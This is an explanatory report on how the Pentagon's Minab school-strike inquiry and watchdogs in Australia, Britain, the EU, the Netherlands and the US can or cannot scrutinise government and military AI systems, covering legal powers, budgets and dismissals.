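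The Pentagon had once employed people to catch this kind of error, but Hegseth cut most of their jobs in 2025. The published figures differ because they cover different offices. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, founded after Kabul, went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to a report shared with The Intercept (2026). Politico found that Central Command's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to torre.news' *Pentagon gutted civilian watchdogs before Iran school strike*. The cuts to that team are more directly relevant to the strike because it served the command that fired the missiles.

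Hegseth could not abolish the offices on his own, because Congress had approved them. The Daily Beast, citing Politico's sources, reported that he could still leave them almost unable to work. He has said such units do nothing for "lethality", his main aim for the armed forces.

The same cuts affected the investigation of mistakes. The Intercept reports that the department was scrapping its database of civilian harm records and developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Wes Bryant, the Pentagon's former chief of civilian harm assessments, told ProPublica that there was "zero accountability". His criticism is informed, but his former office was among those affected.

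A full staff might not have saved the school. The analyst's note dates from 2019, and the record stayed wrong under three administrations, including years when the centre was at full strength. A larger team at Central Command would have made it more likely that someone compared the list with recent satellite pictures, but any estimate of how much more likely would be a guess.

In May 2026 the Defense Department's inspector general, whose office is outside Central Command, published a report on the department's civilian harm work. The office could examine the whole programme, but a programme review cannot explain a particular strike. The office's position had also weakened since January 2025, when Trump dismissed the previous inspector general.

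The legal scholars argued in Lawfare that the Minab investigators themselves should consider whether Hegseth's cuts had helped cause the attack. Officials' comments to Bloomberg suggest that the investigators did consider it. This is to their credit, but it also gave Hegseth a personal interest in when the report came out.

### A mission that Washington did not answer

The UN Human Rights Council set up its Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate the crackdown on protests after Mahsa Amini, a young woman, died in police custody. Its three members, chaired by the Bangladeshi lawyer Sara Hossain, extended their work to the war and published their findings on 17 September 2026 as document A/HRC/63/61. They had written to Washington three times without getting a reply, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

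The UN investigators used satellite images, videos, photographs, weapons analysis, official Iranian statements and interviews with 73 people. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) gives 73 as the total for the entire report, which deals mostly with repression inside Iran, so fewer than 73 knew anything about Minab.

Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base beside it, and specialists identified the weapon as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that Iran does not have. The first missile hit the lower floor of the school, and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission concluded from the direct hits on the middle of the building that the building was "the intended point of impact" and that no missile aimed at the base had gone astray.

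That finding means only that someone aimed at the building, and the planners may have thought it belonged to the navy. The mission found that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because its forces struck while aware of a substantial risk that the target was civilian. It did not find that the planners knew the building was a school. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence".

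This is the least secure part of the mission's work, because recklessness depends on what people knew, and the mission had no planners to question and no target file. It inferred the planners' state of mind largely from how easy the school was to recognise and from the failure to update the intelligence. It drew on the views of civil society groups for the explanation that old intelligence was to blame. The press reports about the 2019 note and the ignored warnings support the inference, and the Pentagon's report would confirm or undermine it.

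Published explanations for the strike differ, which shows how hard it is to establish from outside why a site was targeted. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, says the mission found that the United States had relied on unverified intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. This differs from the outdated-database explanation, and the other accounts of the mission's findings do not mention it.

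The legal standard is also disputed. The mission needed only "reasonable grounds to believe", a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. The Pentagon has in the past taken a narrower view of war crimes. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The head of Central Command said afterwards that the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts. A Lawfare article argues that sufficiently reckless conduct can also qualify.

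The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike that killed 22 people at a sports centre in Lamerd on the same day. Central Command denies carrying out that strike.

The White House dismissed the report as the work of a body that spouts "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US had already withdrawn from the Human Rights Council, accusing it of bias. That concern is reasonable, since several of the council's member governments are hostile to the United States, and Iran itself had called the emergency debate on Minab in March. But in the same report the mission also accused Iran of crimes against humanity, including murder and torture, so it is unlikely to have been trying to help Tehran.

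### What each inquiry could see

| | Pentagon inquiry | UN mission |
|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | The Pentagon, under a general from outside Central Command | The UN Human Rights Council |
| Target file and warnings | Yes | No |
| Planners and missile crews | Yes | No |
| Maven's records | Yes, if it asked for them | No |
| Video, satellite images and missile fragments | Yes for images | Yes, largely through images and weapons specialists |
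| Power to make officials answer | Yes, over serving personnel | No |
| Published findings | No | Yes |

The mission could show that American missiles hit a working school and were aimed at it, but it could say little about why. The Pentagon's investigators could answer that question, and unnamed officials have given reporters parts of their answer. These leaks are useful, but the officials choose what to disclose, and outsiders cannot read the rest.

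### The case for secrecy

The Pentagon has reasons to be cautious about publishing. American attacks on Iran were continuing in July, and a report that explained how analysts find targets, how old their images are and what they miss would help Iran hide or move its forces. Witnesses may speak more freely to an investigating officer if their names and statements are not published. Publishing early could also prejudice a court martial if anyone is charged.

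The military can address most of these worries by withholding sensitive details. Central Command published its investigation of the Kunduz hospital attack less than seven months afterwards, releasing more than 3,000 redacted pages and announcing that 16 people had faced disciplinary action. Said presented his findings on Kabul within ten weeks while keeping the report classified. The Minab inquiry had produced neither a redacted report nor an official summary after more than nine months. Knowing about an old database entry and an unread note would also be of little use to Iran, especially now that the press has described them.

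Officials were considering classifying the findings in June, according to Reader Supported News, a site that republishes other outlets' work. But security is a poor reason to withhold a report until after an election, because the information would be as dangerous after the vote as before it. The date Hegseth's advisers gave their staff makes political convenience the more likely explanation for this part of the delay.

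The case for secrecy is strongest for Maven, because an enemy could exploit details of how the system ranks targets, which sources it trusts and how a user can override it. Much of what the public needs to judge the software's role would therefore probably be blacked out in a published report. Congress could address this by having committee members and staff with clearance read the whole text, as the senators sought when they requested both a complete and an unclassified version.

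The argument for letting a command investigate itself is that it knows its own procedures, can get statements before memories fade, and can correct a fault the next day without waiting for anyone's report. Speed matters in a war because the same old database may contain other schools. The Kabul review is fair evidence for self-investigation, since Said reached credible conclusions in a few weeks that an outsider would have struggled to match.

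This supports having the command investigate first, but not stopping there. Said could be candid about Kabul partly because he was judging a drone team. The Minab findings concern the command that ordered the strike, the secretary who cut its civilian harm staff, and the software the Pentagon was relying on in a war that had not ended. The people responsible for all of these also control the report. Choosing a general from outside Central Command protected the fact-finding but did nothing to ensure publication. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, publicly urged Washington on 27 March to finish its investigation. The general handed in a first version within about five weeks of that appeal, but the families in Minab have still not received an official explanation.

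## Permanent powers and budgets for watchdogs, 2021–2026

Nobody outside the Pentagon has been able to make it hand over the Minab report. Watchdogs over welfare and policing have better prospects of getting information, and since 2021 Australia, Britain and the European Union have all worked on laws that would give them more of it. But watchdogs need money and job security to use such laws, and these have often declined, most abruptly in the United States.

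### A duty to help the Ombudsman

Australia's reform took effect on 15 February 2025, a day after royal assent. The Parliament of Australia's *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* (2025) requires the head of a department to ensure that the department uses its "best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman" in carrying out the Ombudsman's functions. Each official has a matching personal duty. Officials had no such duty in 2017, when the 2014 legal advice on Robodebt was withheld.

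Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, had recommended the duty only for investigations. The government extended it to everything the Ombudsman does, including preliminary inquiries and checks on whether a department has carried out earlier recommendations, as Fellows notes in *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024*, a briefing for members of parliament. The extension is useful because Robodebt's managers also misled the office during a follow-up in 2019, when it was deciding what to say about legality.

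The Ombudsman's staff can now search a department's electronic records remotely, after giving written notice of when they will do so. Managers who do not provide reasonable help with a search commit an offence, with a maximum penalty of 10 penalty units (A$3,300 when the act took effect). Managers can refuse remote access if it would put the records or the computer system at unacceptable risk, but the Ombudsman's staff can then read the files in person at the building.

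While the bill was before parliament, the government and the Ombudsman disagreed about who should decide which material was relevant to an investigation. In its explanatory memorandum, the government expected departments to partition their systems so that investigators would see only relevant material. Iain Anderson, the Ombudsman, replied that after Robodebt his office needed to decide relevance itself. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee agreed with him and recommended a clearer memorandum. In February 2017, Social Services officials had claimed that the 2014 advice was not covered by the Ombudsman's request. By partitioning a database, officials can keep such material from investigators before they ask for it.

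The duty to assist has a weaker sanction than the duty to provide access. An official who ignores it may breach the public service code of conduct, which the official's own agency normally enforces.

Civil Liberties Australia told the committee that the changes were "piecemeal" and would not resolve anyone's complaint. The legal scholar Matthew Groves saw them as a small, sensible part of a wider reform. He hoped that officials would start asking whether they should tell the Ombudsman anything more, which would be a change from 2017.

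The act cannot ensure that the office will use its powers. The office already had the power to issue compulsory notices in 2017 and never issued one. Anderson told the committee that he did not expect to use remote access routinely, and Fellows expects most investigations to run as before. The act also provides no money or staff.

### Candour in Britain

In September 2025, the British government proposed a harsher sanction for officials who mislead investigators. Its Public Office (Accountability) Bill would require public authorities and their staff to be frank with inquiries and inquests. Officials who intentionally or recklessly broke this duty could go to prison for up to two years. The bill followed decades of campaigning by the families of the 97 Liverpool football supporters who died in a crush at Hillsborough stadium in 1989, after which police covered up their own mistakes and blamed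 the fans.

The main dispute was over the government's plan to let the heads of the intelligence agencies control what individual officers could disclose. Bereaved families objected because the chair of the inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing had found that the official account from MI5, the domestic security service, did not match what its officers had thought at the time. The dispute delayed the bill for months. Lawless (2026) reports in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* that the government then agreed the duty would cover the intelligence services, with a "secure process" for information that could affect national security.

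The House of Commons passed the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026. It then went to the House of Lords (Civil Service World, *Duty of candour*, 2026), and Lawless expected approval within weeks. It had still not become law on 29 October, when PoliticsHome's opinion piece *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) argued that it was getting too little scrutiny.

The duty would have had mixed effects on recent police cases. Craig Guildford, the chief constable who wrongly told MPs that his force did not use AI, said he had believed his staff. A criminal penalty for recklessness would not punish an honest mistake, but it would give a chief constable a strong reason to check first. The duty would probably not have helped the data protection regulator, which learned of the bias in police face searches 14 months late. The regulator was not investigating the test results, so nobody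 had asked officials a question that the duty would have required them to answer candidly.

### What a rights body can demand under Article 77

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in welfare, policing, migration and border control (Annex III). Developers of these systems must write technical documentation, keep logs and manage risks. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, can obtain these records. Ireland has named nine such bodies.

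The EU rewrote this right in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the right was due to apply on 2 August. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows the old and new versions side by side.

| | Text of 2024 | Text since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rights body asks | Not specified; it had to inform the market surveillance authority | The market surveillance authority |
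| What it can obtain | Documentation | Information or documentation |
| Which systems | High-risk systems in Annex III | Any system with records under the act |
| Testing | High-risk systems, on a reasoned request | Unchanged |

Under the new text, the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act, must give the rights body the material it needs. Where necessary, the authority must ask the developer or the agency for missing material "without undue delay".

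The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) had opposed the change when it was proposed. In its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), IHREC welcomed the wider range of systems but warned that the regulator would become a gatekeeper. It expected delays, refusals, filtered information and extra work for the regulators.

The final regulation partly addresses this objection. According to its preamble, rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question an agency directly. A data protection authority therefore loses little, because it can still use privacy law. But an equality body with no right under national law to demand files is worse off than under the 2024 text, because it now depends on the regulator.

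If the documentation does not show whether a system breaks the law, the rights body can ask the regulator to organise a technical test. The regulator must run it within a "reasonable time" and involve the body closely. This may be the most valuable part of Article 77, because documentation alone seldom shows whether a model discriminates through proxies such as postcodes. IHREC wanted documentation to count as insufficient whenever it lacks error rates for protected groups, which would usually make testing available. It also asked for time limits, but Article 77 contains none.

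The Omnibus also makes it easier to test for bias. Agencies often say they cannot check for ethnic bias because they are not allowed to hold data on ethnicity. The new Article 4a allows developers and users of AI systems to process such sensitive data where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The act's rules for high-risk systems require developers to look for bias and correct it, but Article 4a does not require the agencies that use a system to do so. Its conditions could also hinder later investigators. An agency must not pass the data to anyone else and must delete it once it has corrected the bias, so an outsider could read the agency's results but not repeat the calculation.

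EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine campaign groups, opposes the article because it could make the use of sensitive data normal. The risk is real, but in the Dutch student grant case, a lack of data left bias unmeasured for years.

### Systems that outsiders cannot look up

A rights body has to know that a system exists before it can request the documentation. Public authorities will have to register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database that anyone can read. A welfare model like Rotterdam's would appear there, so reporters would not have to file requests in dozens of cities to find it.

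The European Commission's *Article 49* makes an exception for police, migration and border systems. Authorities register these in a "secure non-public section" that only the Commission and certain national regulators can open. The entries omit the description of the data a system uses and how it works, as well as the summary of its effects on fundamental rights that other public authorities must file.

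IHREC pointed out that the bodies with rights under Article 77 cannot see this section either. An equality body would have to hear of a police system from a journalist, a complainant or the regulator before it could ask for the file. IHREC suggested that regulators send these bodies summaries.

Police have a fair argument against publishing everything, since a suspect who knew how a watchlist worked could try to avoid it. That argument is much weaker against showing the list to a public watchdog, because Article 77 already requires rights bodies to keep what they obtain confidential.

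Developers can also decide that a system in a high-risk field is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow task. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement for these systems. EDRi and others opposed this, and the final text keeps the requirement but removes from each public entry the countries where the developer sells the system and the reasons for the exemption. Regulators can still ask for the developer's full assessment. The public will have less information about these decisions, even though the Netherlands Court of Audit had found that organisations have an incentive to rate their own systems as low risk.

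The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 77 would give no European watchdog a right to the records of a system like Maven. If a police force used the same software to look for suspects, the act would apply.

### Rules that start later

The main duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

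A government authority that was already using a high-risk system before the duties start has even longer to comply, until 2 August 2030, unless the system's design changes significantly first. The 2030 date was in the original act, but postponing the start of the duties means more systems will qualify for it. The exemption also covers later copies of the same system. If one city starts using a new fraud model in November 2027 and a second city buys the same model in 2029, neither has to meet the high-risk rules until August 2030.

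The delay also weakens the right to see documentation under Article 77, because no one has to write that documentation yet. An equality body that asks about a welfare model in 2026 may find that the developer has no technical file of the kind the act requires. It would then have to rely on other laws or on whatever records the agency has chosen to keep.

EU lawmakers justified the delay by pointing out that the technical standards for developers were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Forcing agencies to comply without either could have wasted a lot of money. EDRi answered that the EU should have provided guidance and resources instead of changing the dates. Its criticism is strongest on the national authorities, because member states were responsible for setting them up, and governments that were slow to do so have now gained extra time for their own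 systems.

### A national task on €3.6 million

In January 2023 the Dutch data protection authority opened a unit to coordinate oversight of algorithms. The government gave it €1 million for the first year, rising to €3.6 million a year from 2026. The unit looks for risks that span government and business, publishes regular reports on them and helps other regulators work together. It got no new enforcement powers.

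The budget is small for that task. In 2024, central government organisations reported 433 current or past AI systems to the Court of Audit, and municipalities, police forces and private companies have many more. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a single welfare system. At that price, the unit's entire budget would pay for about 14 reviews a year.

A watchdog that is short of staff cannot make use of its legal powers. Someone has to notice a suspicious system and know which files should exist. A data scientist has to read the files and design a test, a lawyer has to defend the request if the agency refuses, and the office has to spare all these people for months. An agency can outlast a small watchdog by answering slowly. Slow answers delayed even the Dutch parliamentary inquiry, which could demand documents by law.

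Governments can also respond quietly to criticism by withholding money from a watchdog. The Dutch authority is funded through the budget of the justice ministry, whose work it supervises. The childcare inquiry recommended a larger budget for the authority, but according to one opposition member, the cabinet refused. Nobody has shown that the refusal was a punishment, and the cabinet was short of money for many things. The authority is still in an awkward position because it has to ask for staff from a government it may fine.

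In 2025 Belgium's federal government agreed to cut the budget of Unia, the national equality body, by 25%, according to FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights. EU directives adopted in 2024 require member states to give equality bodies enough staff, technology and money to do their work. IHREC argued that Article 77 adds to that work, so governments should pay for it. The EU has expanded what these bodies may request, but national governments still decide how many staff they have to make those requests.

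The Netherlands also opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022. An entry usually explains what a system is for, what data it uses and what role humans play in the decision. The register costs far less than an investigation and can help outsiders check whether an agency does what it said it would. Amsterdam's entry for its welfare model, for example, stated how the city would judge the model after the pilot. But no general law requires Dutch agencies to use the register, and in 2024 the auditors found only 5% of central government's AI systems in it, so outsiders can't tell from a missing entry whether an agency uses AI.

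### Dismissals and closures in Washington

In 2022 the US Congress tightened the law that protects inspectors general. A president who wants to dismiss one must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons specific to that person. On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email without notice, citing changing priorities. They included the inspectors general of the defence, health and labour departments.

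Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate anyone. She reasoned that reinstatement would achieve little, because Trump could follow the required procedure by sending Congress notice and then dismiss them again 30 days later.

The offices themselves survived, and career staff kept publishing reports. The Pentagon's inspector general's office issued its report on civilian harm in May 2026, under new leadership. Trump had also left the inspectors general at the justice and homeland security departments in place. But everyone who has held such a post since January 2025 knows how quickly they can lose it, and outsiders cannot see which investigations a cautious inspector general decides not to open.

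In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds that Congress had approved for the council that coordinates the inspectors general. The council's website, which gives the public a single place to find their reports, went offline. The budget office released some of the money after Republican senators objected.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was easier to disable because it needs three of its five members for a quorum. The board reviews counterterrorism programmes, can read classified material, and had been examining facial recognition at airports. One seat was already empty in January 2025 when Trump dismissed all three Democrats. The remaining member, a Republican, could not open a new review or issue a report in the board's name.

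In May 2025 a judge ordered the government to let two of the dismissed members return, but an appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case. Although the board's budget and legal powers had not changed, the three dismissals had left it unable to act as a body. Staff could continue work in progress.

In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security moved to close three internal watchdogs: its civil rights office, with about 150 staff, and the ombudsmen for immigration detention and for citizenship applications. Around 300 people were to lose their jobs. The department argued that the offices obstructed immigration enforcement and added bureaucracy. Advocacy groups sued, pointing out that Congress had created the offices, and the department then said it would keep them open and fill the posts required by law. It could do so with a fraction of the former staff, much as the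 Pentagon did with its civilian protection centre.

The civil rights office had helped to oversee the department's use of facial recognition. From mid-2025, immigration agents used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people in the street and compare their faces with government records. Previously, someone misidentified in this way could have complained to the civil rights office, whose investigators knew the technology. The department's inspector general could still examine the app, but also has to cover the rest of the department, which has more than 200,000 employees.

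### Whether there are too many watchdogs

Critics of these bodies make three complaints: they duplicate one another, they cost money, and they slow down useful systems.

Watchdogs themselves share the concern about duplication. IHREC warned that Ireland's nine bodies might send the same agency overlapping requests, or that each might leave a case to the others. It proposed a single national channel for notifying and coordinating them. Several watchdogs could have protected Robodebt's victims, but for years none of them stopped the scheme, and adding another would not have helped if it had believed the same officials.

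But overlap between watchdogs has also helped investigations succeed. When the Swedish Social Insurance Agency refused to release the data on its fraud model, reporters got the file from the inspectorate that supervises the agency. In Australia, the royal commission uncovered what the Ombudsman had missed. A shared channel for requests, as IHREC suggests, would spare agencies much of the nuisance and still let several offices reach their own conclusions.

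Robodebt lost A$565 million before the later settlement, while the royal commission that explained it had a budget of about A$30 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of oversight, because most reviews don't uncover a failure that large and nobody counts the ones that find nothing. Even so, a watchdog would pay for itself if it occasionally prevented one.

The argument about speed deserves more weight because halting or delaying a useful system also does harm, as the Dutch auditors pointed out. The EU's postponement reflects a similar concern that rules would take effect before anyone could explain how to follow them. The best answer is to give reviewers deadlines and enough staff to meet them, since a regulator with two data scientists will delay a good system for longer than one with twenty.

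Britain plans to reduce overlap by bringing oversight of police facial recognition into a single body. Police would have one set of rules, and the public would have one place to complain. The government could also weaken oversight more easily, by cutting one budget or replacing one head, so the terms of the head's appointment will matter more than they did when several offices shared the work.
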